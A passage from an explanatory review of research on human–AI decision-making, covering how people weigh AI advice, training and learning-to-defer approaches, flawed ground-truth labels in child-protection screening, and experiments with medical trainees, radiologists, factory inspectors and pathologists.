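(This $c$ is a weight, unrelated to the reluctance above.) If the two sources err independently, Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. The participants gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and themselves 1.6. Suppose someone's own research suggests a 30% chance that a statement is true and the AI estimates 80%. Bayes' rule gives 63%, so the best answer is "true". With the participants' weights, the result is 44%, so the person answers "false".

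Correcting the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. When people in the first stage were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. The analysis was not preregistered and assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, but the difference between the two effects is large.

This may not hold for experts. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists gave their own judgement a weight of 0.87, close to the ideal, and gave the AI only 0.26. They suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

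The gain from dividing up the cases shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, replaced GPT-4o. The AI alone would be right 86.4% of the time, people who saw its estimates 83.0%, and the best division of cases 86.7%. These figures understate the newer model's accuracy, because in 12 of the 20 supposed errors the researchers checked, the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous.

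### Better training or a different division of labour

Anyone who knows an AI's errors well enough to teach them could often write a program that uses that knowledge instead. In the question-answering experiment, the program would only have needed to send questions on the AI's good topics to the AI and the rest to people. This would have reached the estimated ceiling of 83 without any teaching.

Computer scientists call this approach "learning to defer". Mozannar and colleagues compared it with teaching in their simulation with photographs. The best such program reached 97.1%, slightly more than the 96.5% that simulated trainees reached after 14 examples. Those trainees remembered every lesson and applied it perfectly, but real workers deferred on half of the questions that the AI got wrong.

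Mozannar and colleagues still prefer teaching for some settings, partly because the law may require a person to decide. A person can also notice an error that nobody foresaw or allow for an unusually busy day at the hospital, while a program can only use the division of cases it has learned.

When people must make the decision, the fact-checking results suggest teaching amateurs about their own mistakes before teaching them about the AI's. Simple feedback may not be enough, since participants saw the right answer after every statement and were still overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues did not test training, but they estimated that weighing the evidence perfectly would have raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, slightly less than the gain when the AI took over the confident cases.

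On fake reviews, people could have gained much more by trusting the model. Lai and colleagues suspect that their tutorials achieved little partly because the tutorials failed to establish the right level of trust. They recommend teaching a model's strengths along with its weaknesses.

Training people in the task itself can also make their separate judgements more accurate. Reading the guidelines raised people's unaided accuracy on reviews from 54.6% to 60.4%. According to the formula for the confirmation tree, this would raise the combined accuracy from about 73% to 78%, above the 74% that people reached with a tutorial and every kind of on-screen help. An employer might not need to train everyone. Berger and colleagues found that the least accurate people gained 17 points over working with AI advice if a highly accurate person broke ties, but lost a point if the tie-breaker was as inaccurate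 as they were.

But the formula assumes that people and the AI err independently, and a tutorial built from a model's own patterns tends to make their errors more alike. People taught that "Chicago" suggests a fake review will tend to misjudge the same genuine reviews as the model. Their agreement with it is then weaker evidence that the answer is right, and a tie-breaker with the same training is less likely to catch the mistake.

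## When people know things the AI does not, or want something it does not predict

All the scores compared so far count a decision as right if it matches a recorded answer. Few people would dispute that standard for the protein in a meal, and it is a fair approximation for hotel reviews, although the label covers only one kind of fake. It is harder to apply at a child-protection agency, where staff want to know which children are in danger but the records show which children a court removed from home. Staff also hear information from callers that the AI never receives.

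### How a better worker gets a worse score

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions. Its answer matches the recorded outcome in 90% of cases, and the recorded outcome matches the real goal in 80%. Someone who always follows the AI meets the goal when the AI matches a record that is right, and also when it departs from a record that is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of cases is

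$$0.9\times 0.8+0.1\times 0.2=0.74$$

Dana, a made-up worker, ignores the AI and meets the goal in 80% of cases. If her errors are independent of the record's, the share in which she matches the record is

$$0.8\times 0.8+0.2\times 0.2=0.68$$

| | Meets the goal | Matches the record |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 74% | 90% |
| Dana | 80% | 68% |

Dana is six points better than the AI at the actual job, but feedback based on the record scores her 22 points lower. In every 100 cases, the feedback marks her wrong 32 times, and in half of those she was right. Someone who follows the AI fails to meet the goal 26 times but is marked right in 18 of those cases, because the AI has reproduced the record's mistakes. If Dana took the feedback seriously, she would defer to the AI more often, which would raise her score towards 90% but lower her real success rate towards 74%.

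The usual measures of reliance have the same weakness. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, they cover only the cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's, and they depend on which of the two was right and whether the person switched. If Dana's errors are also independent of the AI's, the two disagree on about 36 cases in 100. Dana is right in 21 of these and the AI in 15 when answers are judged by the goal, but Dana is right in 7 and the AI in 29 when they are judged by the record. If she always keeps her own answer, she looks sensible by the first count and stubborn by the second.

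Scores based on a faulty record can still rank workers correctly. A worker who meets the goal in a share $g$ of cases, with errors independent of the record's, matches the record in a share $0.2+0.6g$, so better workers still score higher, although a real difference of ten points shrinks to six. The ranking goes wrong when workers are compared with the AI, because the AI learned from the record and shares its mistakes. This feedback could still help someone learn the task, but it is a poor guide to when to overrule the AI.

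The result also depends on assuming independence. If the record was wrong in all ten cases where the AI disagreed with it, someone who followed the AI would meet the goal in 90% of cases. If the record was right in all ten, the figure would be 70%. An agency that knows only that the AI matches the record in 90% of cases and that the record is right in 80% can't tell whether Dana should follow the AI.

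### When only the information differs

Information asymmetry does less damage if the record is sound, as it was in the house-price experiment of Holstein and colleagues.

The researchers recruited 664 people through social media and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Participants saw eight features of each of 24 houses, along with a model's prediction of its price, and made their own estimate. They saw the true price after each of the first 12 houses but not after the last 12, which served as the test. The researchers had withheld three of the eight features from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%. They balanced the houses so that the missing features would have raised the model's prediction for half of them and lowered it for the other half. Otherwise, participants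 could have done well by always guessing higher than the model.

One group received no prompt about the missing features. A second group read a message before training that named the three features the model lacked. A third group read the same message and then saw it again beside every house, with the three features highlighted.

| Prompt | How much closer than the model people came to the true price |
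|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| Once, before training | $15,560 |
| Before training and beside every house | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model comfortably, but neither prompt made a significant difference to accuracy. People seem to have worked out the useful features from the feedback, since 80% of them mentioned at least one of the withheld features when describing how they made their estimates. Beating this model was a modest achievement, because the researchers had withheld from it the three features that best predicted the price. Nobody made estimates without the model, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

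The constant reminders did change how experienced house-hunters reached their estimates. Without reminders, they tended to disregard the model, and one wrote that its predictions were no help because it was missing information. With reminders, their estimates were much closer to those from a formula that combined the model's prediction with the three withheld features. They were apparently starting from the prediction and adjusting it for what the model lacked, as the researchers had hoped.

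Among less experienced people, the single early prompt slightly increased errors, by 0.035 standard deviations. Holstein and colleagues suspect that it lowered trust in the model without showing people how to use it better. But the standard error was 0.018 and this was one of six such comparisons, so the increase may be due to chance.

A less obvious difficulty is that people's extra facts may overlap with information the model already uses. The heating predicts the price quite well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one point, because the other features already carried most of the same information. If newer houses tend to have better heating, a model that uses the year of construction has largely accounted for it. Someone who then raises the estimate because of the heating counts the same advantage twice. Participants avoided this mistake in the test, probably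 because the heating hardly varied among the practice houses and the feedback showed that it was of little use. People without such feedback could not easily tell which of their extra facts added information the model lacked.

How much people can gain also depends on how their errors relate to the AI's. Suppose a person and an AI both estimate a number, and neither is systematically too high or too low. Let $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_a$ be the typical sizes of their errors and $\rho$ the correlation between them. If the person moves a small fraction $w$ of the way towards the AI's estimate, their average squared error changes by about

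$$2w\,(\rho\,\sigma_h\sigma_a-\sigma_h^2)$$

This is always an improvement if $\rho$ is negative, however inaccurate the AI is, but if $\rho$ is positive, an inaccurate enough AI makes things worse. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) prove a similar result for people who are unsure how good their own information is compared with the AI's. They show that when the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, some strategies guarantee an improvement. This condition is hard to meet. For example, a social worker and a model that both rely on a family's past will probably tend to err in the same direction.

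### Screening reports of child maltreatment

Staff at child-protection hotlines in the United States decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016, those in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score to help them. According to Allegheny County (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. It uses administrative records, while the worker also knows what the caller said. The worker must decide whether to investigate the report, which is a different question from whether the child will be removed.

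Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, draw on earlier interviews and observations at the agency. Workers there were mainly concerned with a child's immediate safety. The designers meant the long-term score to complement that concern, but workers weren't sure how to combine the two and had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool. Existing measures of the workers' performance used the tool's own target. The researchers object that this assumes workers should "learn to act like the system would".

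They sketched two kinds of training. In one, workers would practise on real past cases, combining their own judgement with the AI's prediction and getting immediate feedback. In the other, workers would guess the score the model had given a case and then see how close they had come.

Kawakami and colleagues then tested training in the 2023 randomized online experiment. Novices practised AI-assisted screening decisions at an accelerated pace, without affecting real families. They came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations of their decisions showed that the disagreement came from the written case narratives, which the AI did not have. Participants had used these narratives to learn when to rely on the AI's predictions.

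The researchers introduced the term "critical use" to describe what the novices were learning: weighing an AI's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks. They present it as a form of appropriate reliance based on how a person decides, so one can look for it without knowing the right answer.

Two screeners might overrule the same high score for different reasons. The first thinks the score probably reflects old reports about a man who has since moved out, and notes that the caller described only a child who was late for school. The second thinks the scores are always too high. If their decisions were graded against a label, both would be marked right or both wrong. By the standard of critical use, only the first did well, even if something terrible happened later that nobody could have foreseen.

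### Whether resembling experts is enough

A novice who disagrees with an AI in the same way experienced workers do has learned something, since random doubt would not produce that pattern. But whether the novice's decisions are better depends on how good the experienced workers are, and there are reasons to doubt them. The Allegheny staff had almost no training with their tool. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, calculate that most children whom California agencies first confirmed as victims between 2014 and 2019 had been named in an earlier report that nobody investigated. Some of those reports may have given no cause for concern at the time, but trainees still should not simply copy the experienced workers' decisions.

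Experienced workers may also share a bias. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, social workers without an algorithm investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children with similar risk scores. Only 170 of the children were Black, and equal scores don't guarantee equal risk, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a novice who learned to match those workers' decisions would reproduce the gap.

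Judging the reasoning directly avoids some of this but has other problems. The AI's prediction may already account for a detail that appears only in the narrative, as with the heating in the houses. If a caller mentions that the family has been in trouble before, the score may already reflect that. A worker who then raises her estimate of the risk will sound thoughtful, even though she is counting the same trouble twice.

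Holstein and colleagues cite evidence that asking experts to write down their criteria can push them towards ones that are easy to express but less reliable. A standard based on explanations might therefore favour people who argue well over people who judge well. When nobody can score decisions, critical use seems best understood as a condition that good ones should usually meet. To find out whether it leads to better decisions, researchers need some evidence of what later happened to the children.

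### Judging decisions by hospital records

Grimon and Mills obtained such evidence in a field trial, using hospital records that the algorithm's developers did not have. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child.

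The score predicted removal to foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past involvement with child protection and did not include the new allegation. Before the trial, the workers had training meant to keep them from deciding by the score alone. Grimon and Mills don't call this training in critical use, but it was. In one example, a child with no history might have a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. In another, a child with a long history would probably have a high score, but there should be no investigation if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

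The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (60%) | 0.004 |

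This is encouraging but not conclusive. The researchers specified the six outcomes in advance, but not how to combine them, and a simpler count of hospital visits gave a weaker result (p = 0.100). They also did not preregister the analysis of the worst 1%. Hospital visits are a proxy too, since many mistreated children never see a doctor. But the algorithm predicts a different proxy, so the workers could not have improved the result just by agreeing with the algorithm.

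Access to the score did not change the overall rate of investigation, which stayed at about 30% of reports, or lead teams to investigate high-scoring children more often. A researcher who had only counted how often people followed the score would have concluded that it made no difference. Measuring removals, the outcome the algorithm predicts, would not have shown a difference either. The trial found no detectable effect on removals, though it was too small to detect even a fairly large one.

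Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for what had changed. Notes from the meetings support this, as teams with the score seem to have paid more attention to matters such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances. The benefits were concentrated among the more complex reports.

There was also a target mismatch, because the algorithm predicted how much danger a child was in, while workers had to decide where an investigation would do the most good. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, and another visit might have achieved little. The mismatch would remain even if removal were a perfect measure of danger.

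The trial doesn't show what the training contributed, because the same trained workers handled both groups of families. The researchers believe it mattered that workers understood what went into the score. They also estimate that the teams did better with the algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone, but they could not test this because letting an algorithm decide was neither legal nor practical.

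### What carries over from the simpler tasks

None of these studies compared the same training with and without a trustworthy ground truth, so any conclusion about which earlier lessons carry over is largely inference.

It should still be better to teach people a specific weakness of an AI than to teach them only that it is fallible, which is what the debugging exercises of He and colleagues did. "The score does not include today's allegation" is a more useful lesson, and a teacher can get it from the list of the model's inputs without scoring any decisions. But the house-price experiment suggests that people who get good feedback may not need to be told. The lesson should help people more if they don't get such feedback, but none of these studies tested this.

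The warning about updates should apply here too. If a county added police records to its model, a worker who had learned to adjust its predictions for a parent's arrests would then count those arrests twice.

Guessing the model's score is a promising exercise for the same reason. The right answer is whatever the model produced, so the feedback is accurate even if the model predicts the wrong thing. The exercise could teach a worker which factors change the score, and therefore which ones it already takes into account, but not whether to follow the score.

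It is less clear whether explanations would help. If a social worker had to work out the answer from an explanation, as participants did in the nutrition experiments, she might well learn why a model predicts that a child will be removed from home. But she would be learning what tends to come before a removal, and might mistake that for what puts a child in danger.

Methods that select lessons by comparing the AI's errors with the person's depend most on the ground truth. In the worked example, the AI's error rate measured against the record is 10% and Dana's is 32%. If those rates held for every kind of case, the algorithm of Mozannar and colleagues would teach her to always defer to the AI, and her real success rate would fall by six points. The algorithm also needs a stored copy of what the person sees. In the Colorado trial, the text of new reports never reached the servers that the algorithm's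 developers used.

Telling people how accurate an AI is has the same problem, because "90% accurate" means that its predictions match the record 90% of the time. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) proposes using the outcomes of past cases to estimate whether the person or the model would probably do better on a new one. That would suit a task like pricing houses, but in child protection it would favour the model wherever the model had learned mistakes in the record.

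The outcomes are also incomplete. Holstein and colleagues note that a report has an investigation result only if somebody decided to investigate it. Past cases therefore give a trainee little feedback about reports that workers wrongly dismissed.

An agency could partly fix this by checking a sample of decisions against the real goal, for instance by having reviewers study the full files some months later. In the worked example, the agency would need about 390 cases for Dana's six-point advantage over the AI to reach two standard errors. Reviewers would need to examine only the 140 or so on which she and the AI disagreed, because on the others they are either both right or both wrong.

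## Tests with factory workers and medical trainees

Hospitals and factories can sometimes find out whether a decision was right, while child-protection agencies often never do. A laboratory can examine a tumour after surgery, and a factory can test whether a circuit board works. Researchers can therefore score medical and factory decisions much as they did in the simpler tasks, but with participants who do the work or are training for it.

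### Trainees reading lung scans

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. The 576 participants, medical trainees with no experience of reading scans, had to decide whether a lung nodule was malignant or benign. Laboratory tests after surgery had confirmed the malignant nodules, and the benign ones had shown no significant change in three years.

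Every trainee attended a one-hour lecture, watched a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, and then diagnosed 30 new scans, half of which showed malignant nodules. The AI outlined the nodule in green, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly, and the researchers warned trainees that it could be wrong. The first experiment split 336 trainees into four groups of 84, which had the AI's help only during the workshop, only while diagnosing, in both phases or in neither.

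| AI help | Accuracy | Cancers missed | Benign nodules called malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 21% | 43% |
| During the workshop only | 71.0% | 25% | 33% |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 29% | 20% |
| In both phases | 81.3% | 17% | 21% |

(The last column is a calculation from the published averages.)

Adding the AI to the workshop made trainees 3.2 percentage points more accurate when they later worked without it, or about one more correct answer in 30. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 6.3 points, so the effect is probably real but may be very small. Trainees who had the AI's help both during and after the workshop were nearly as accurate as the AI, which was right 83.3% of the time.

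Having the AI in the workshop helped trainees accept its good advice, but there is little sign that it helped them recognize bad advice. Among trainees who had the AI while diagnosing, those who had also used it in the workshop overruled 15.5% of its correct answers, while the others overruled 22.8%. Both groups overruled about two-thirds of its five wrong answers.

He, Li and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the workshop made trainees better at judging when to overrule the AI. They rely on a second analysis, which treats the AI as calling a nodule malignant only if its estimate was at least 95%. Under that rule, a trainee who saw an estimate of 80% and answered "malignant" counts as overruling the AI, even though she agreed with it. The rule raises the number of AI errors from five to 13, and at least eight of those 13 must be cancers that the AI had rated as more likely malignant than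 not.

### Learning while using the AI

The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, tested whether people learn from an AI that helps them while they work. Everyone diagnosed the last 15 scans alone. Trainees who had the AI's help with the first 15 scans got 87.7% of the last 15 right, compared with 77.8% for trainees who never had its help.

In the nutrition experiments, by contrast, people who saw a recommendation with its explanation showed no measurable learning. He, Li and colleagues suggest that their trainees learned because the scan stayed in view and they had to study it to reach a diagnosis. The trainees also had a reason to try, since the top 3% won about $29. Repetition may also have helped, as in the exercise experiment, because the trainees saw the AI assess 15 nodules.

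The comparison also favored the AI. The trainees without it apparently never found out whether their diagnoses were right, while those with it got something close to feedback because its answers were usually correct. A control group that saw the true diagnosis after each scan would show whether the AI teaches better than ordinary supervised practice.

A third group had the AI only in the workshop, in a reduced version that showed the outline and the probability but not the other features. They scored 82.4% on the last 15 scans, 4.7 percentage points more than trainees who never had the AI. He, Li and colleagues describe this effect as smaller than the full version's effect in the first experiment, but the gain in accuracy was slightly larger (4.7 points against 3.2). The two experiments used different scans and trainees, so the gains are hard to compare, but they are no evidence that the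 extra features helped.

### Whether trainees make the same mistakes

Hospitals often ask for a second opinion, which is worth less if both doctors tend to make the same mistakes. To measure this, He, Li and colleagues formed every possible committee of three trainees from the same group and let the majority decide each scan. If three people are each right with probability $p$ and err independently, their majority is right with probability

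$$3p^2-2p^3$$

The researchers compared the committees' real accuracy with this kind of benchmark, allowing for each member's own accuracy.

| AI help | One trainee | Committee | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment, all 30 scans* | | | |
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During the workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
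| In both phases | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| *Second experiment, last 15 scans* | | | |
| None | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Reduced version, during the workshop | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| With the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% |

One might expect people who all see the same AI to make the same mistakes. Instead, trainees who used it while diagnosing made more varied ones, and their committees gained about seven points over a single trainee, compared with under three points for trainees without AI. A likely reason is that untaught beginners share misconceptions. They called 43% of the benign nodules malignant, probably often the same ones, and the AI corrected many of these errors. Three trainees with help in both phases would together have beaten the AI by more than five points, although no group did so individually. (These committees existed only in the calculation, so their members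 never talked to each other.)

He, Li and colleagues also conclude that AI help during the workshop makes trainees' errors more alike. The evidence for this is weaker. The gap between the committees and the benchmark grew only from 5.1 to 6.4 points in the first experiment and from 5.2 to 5.8 in the second. The researchers report both increases as statistically significant, but they tested them on 5,000 simulated draws from the same trainees. Adding draws makes the simulation more precise but doesn't show whether other trainees would behave the same way. Committees whose members had the AI in the workshop were still more accurate than those whose members did not.

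### Experienced inspectors

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested AI help on people who already knew their job. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience inspected 200 images of circuit boards, comparing each with a picture of a faultless board. All of them saw an AI's quality score for each board, from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap highlighting where the AI had detected a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the same two kinds of help.

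The researchers told participants that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often. Participants had no training in where it erred, so the experiments tested real-time assistance, not onboarding.

The main measure was balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{good boards approved}}{\text{all good boards}}+\frac{\text{defective boards rejected}}{\text{all defective boards}}\right)$$

Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here, because only 28 of the 200 boards were defective. A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time without finding a single defect, but would have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. (The researchers excluded two workers who did exactly that.)

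The heatmap raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists, without slowing either group down. The published percentages also imply the following average counts:

| | Right | Defects or lesions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *200 circuit boards, 28 defective* | | | |
| AI alone | 195 | 2 | 3 |
| Workers with the score | 187 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
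| Workers with the score and heatmap | 197 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| *50 X-rays, 7 with lesions* | | | |
| AI alone | 45 | 2 | 3 |
| Radiologists with the score | 35.5 | 0.7 | 13.8 |
| Radiologists with the score and heatmap | 39.5 | 0.7 | 9.8 |

Factory workers with the heatmap did better than the AI, which is unusual. Senoner and colleagues report that these workers overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers who saw only the score. But the AI made only five errors, so these percentages describe how people handled five boards. Most of the heatmap's benefit came from the other 195 boards, where workers with the score alone rejected about 13 correct predictions and workers with the heatmap rejected about three. Workers with the heatmap found nearly all of the defects that the AI had missed, but they overlooked about as many that it had flagged.

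Inspectors can check the AI's answers, unlike Marvin's players in the defective-object game, and this probably explains much of this success. An inspector can look at the highlighted spot, compare it with the picture of a faultless board, and see whether a component is missing. She doesn't need a mental model of the AI's errors if she can check each answer in a few seconds.

This may also be why experience mattered so little. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers, expecting them to benefit less because they lacked the knowledge to use the heatmaps. The online workers' balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

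The heatmap was less useful for X-rays, where a shadow is harder to check than a missing component. With it, radiologists followed 82.1% of the correct predictions, up from 72.4%, but they overruled 50.8% of the wrong ones, down from 57.7%. As with the trainees in the lung-scan workshop, the gain came from accepting more correct predictions.

Neither experiment included people working without an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the field, found positive results for AI help in 76 of 87 studies that compared people with and without an AI. But the radiologists in these experiments got fewer X-rays right than the AI alone, even with the heatmap.

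### When one mistake is worse than another

In Marvin's game, accepting any wrong label cost the same. In a factory, shipping a faulty board usually costs more than discarding a good one, and in a hospital, missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If a missed defect costs $c_m$ and a false alarm costs $c_f$, an inspector should reject a product when the probability that it is defective is greater than

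$$\frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}$$

If missing a defect is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a worker should reject any product with more than a 5% chance of being defective. She would then often be right to overrule an AI prediction of "faultless", even though most of the products she rejects would be fine. She would look too distrustful by the usual count of appropriate reliance.

Whether the radiologists did better than the AI therefore depends on how much worse a missed lesion is than a false alarm. With the heatmap, they missed 1.3 fewer lesions than the AI in 50 images but raised 6.8 more false alarms, so they did better only if a missed lesion is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy puts them slightly ahead of the AI because, with seven lesions among 50 images, it weights one missed lesion the same as about six false alarms.

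The same problem affects the lung-scan results. Trainees who had the AI only while diagnosing were almost eight points more accurate than trainees with no AI, but they missed more cancers. If a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm, they did worse overall with the AI.

These break-even points also depend on how common the disease is. If only 1% of X-rays showed a lesion and the error rates of the radiologists and the AI stayed the same, a missed lesion would have to be about 80 times as bad as a false alarm for the radiologists to do better than the AI, because far more patients without lesions could receive false alarms. According to the review of healthcare studies, frequent false alarms from an AI also add to clinicians' work.

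### When defects are rare

Error rates probably don't stay the same, however, because people who seldom see a problem stop expecting one. A September 2026 article in The Pathologist gave the example of biopsies from the lining of the womb. Few are malignant, so pathologists come to expect harmless findings and may overlook subtle abnormalities. In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, 14% of the images showed a defect or lesion, more than participants would normally see at work, and half of the lung scans were malignant. People may therefore miss a larger share of problems at work than they did in these tests.

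It is also harder to learn an AI's errors on the job when defects are rare. If one board in 200 were defective and the AI missed 7% of defects, as the one at Siemens did, it would miss one defect in about 2,800 boards, or roughly a shift's work at ten seconds a board. Marvin's players encountered errors far more often. The inspector would also learn of the missed defect only if somebody found it later. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) point out in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* that quality problems often emerge later in production or afterwards.

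Selected examples should therefore be more useful in a factory than in the game, because a teacher could collect a year's missed defects and show them to a new inspector in an hour. The debugging exercises suggest that the teacher should also say how rare these failures are.

Real inspection systems sometimes make errors that are simple enough to teach. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a robot cell that checks kitchen hoods on a working assembly line. Its defect detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its mistakes were false alarms on white hoods. A worker could remember to recheck rejected white hoods as easily as Marvin's players remembered the rule about small circles.

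The robot cell reduced the time for each check from 82 to 61 seconds, and operators looked at the part 82% less often, which the researchers regard as a lighter visual workload. This would be a good result if operators still looked whenever the AI was likely to be wrong, but operators who don't look can't spot defects the AI misses. Oppermann and colleagues, who spent two years running workshops and interviews with manufacturers, warn that workers may come to depend on automation and gradually lose the ability to question its decisions.

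Training may reduce that risk. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect*, a study of training for manufacturing work, found that partially automated AI during training led to better motivation, engagement and skill acquisition. Knowledge of the product may also help. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looking for visual defects in video games became less accurate when the AI misdescribed or misclassified something, but detailed information about the defects partly offset this.

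### What pathologists ask about an AI

Researchers chose the lessons in all these experiments. In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) instead asked 21 pathologists what they would want to learn about an AI, interviewing them before, during and after showing them its predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know much more than the reasons for each prediction. They compared the AI to a colleague they might ask for a second opinion, whose standards and habits they would want to know beforehand.

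Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, list the main requests:

- how well the AI performs, especially on cases that people find difficult;
- what information it uses, such as whether it sees the patient's history;
- who supplied the diagnoses it learned from, and whether it tends to grade cancers too severely or too leniently;
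- what its developers designed it to do best, such as missing few tumours or raising few false alarms.

The defective-object and question-answering experiments taught something like the first item, and the house-price experiment taught the second. None of the four main experiments taught the other items, and most had no reason to. The amount of protein in a meal isn't a matter of opinion, but pathologists can disagree about how severe a cancer is, so an AI's answers there depend partly on whose judgements it learned from.

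The pathologists also reacted much more strongly to missed tumours than to false alarms, because they could check a false alarm but nothing would draw their attention to a tumour the AI had missed. The developers adjusted the model to miss fewer tumours.

Cai and colleagues turned the requests into slides for 20 pathologists, who then graded biopsies with and without the AI. Performance figures alone had been of little use because pathologists didn't know how their own weaknesses compared with the AI's. The slides therefore included a rule about a common human mistake, grading the mildest cancers one step too high, with advice for pathologists who were unsure between the two lowest grades to consider the AI's answer carefully if it chose the lower one. Unlike most lessons in the earlier experiments, this rule described when people were likely to be wrong themselves.

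Seventeen pathologists completed a survey at the end of the study. Nine mentioned the rule, and several called it the most useful part of the training.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the rule | 78% | 71% |
| Did not mention it | 72% | 69% |

The difference between the two groups was statistically significant with the AI but not without it, which suggests that those who remembered the rule were not simply better pathologists. Cai and colleagues caution that they made this comparison after the fact and can't infer a cause. They also did not test whether the gap was significantly larger with the AI than without it. Everyone had seen the slides, so there was no untrained group for measuring the effect of the training. The eight who didn't mention the rule had received a summary of the slides every week for eight weeks, and some participants admitted they had not reread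 it.

The pathologists wanted general information about the AI before using it, but what helped people most in the experiments with professionals was heatmaps, which explained one prediction at a time to people who had been told almost nothing about the AI in general. The Siemens workers who saw only the score might have rejected fewer correct predictions if they had known that the AI was wrong on just five of 200 boards. Researchers could test this by giving some inspectors heatmaps, some a briefing on the AI's record, and some both.
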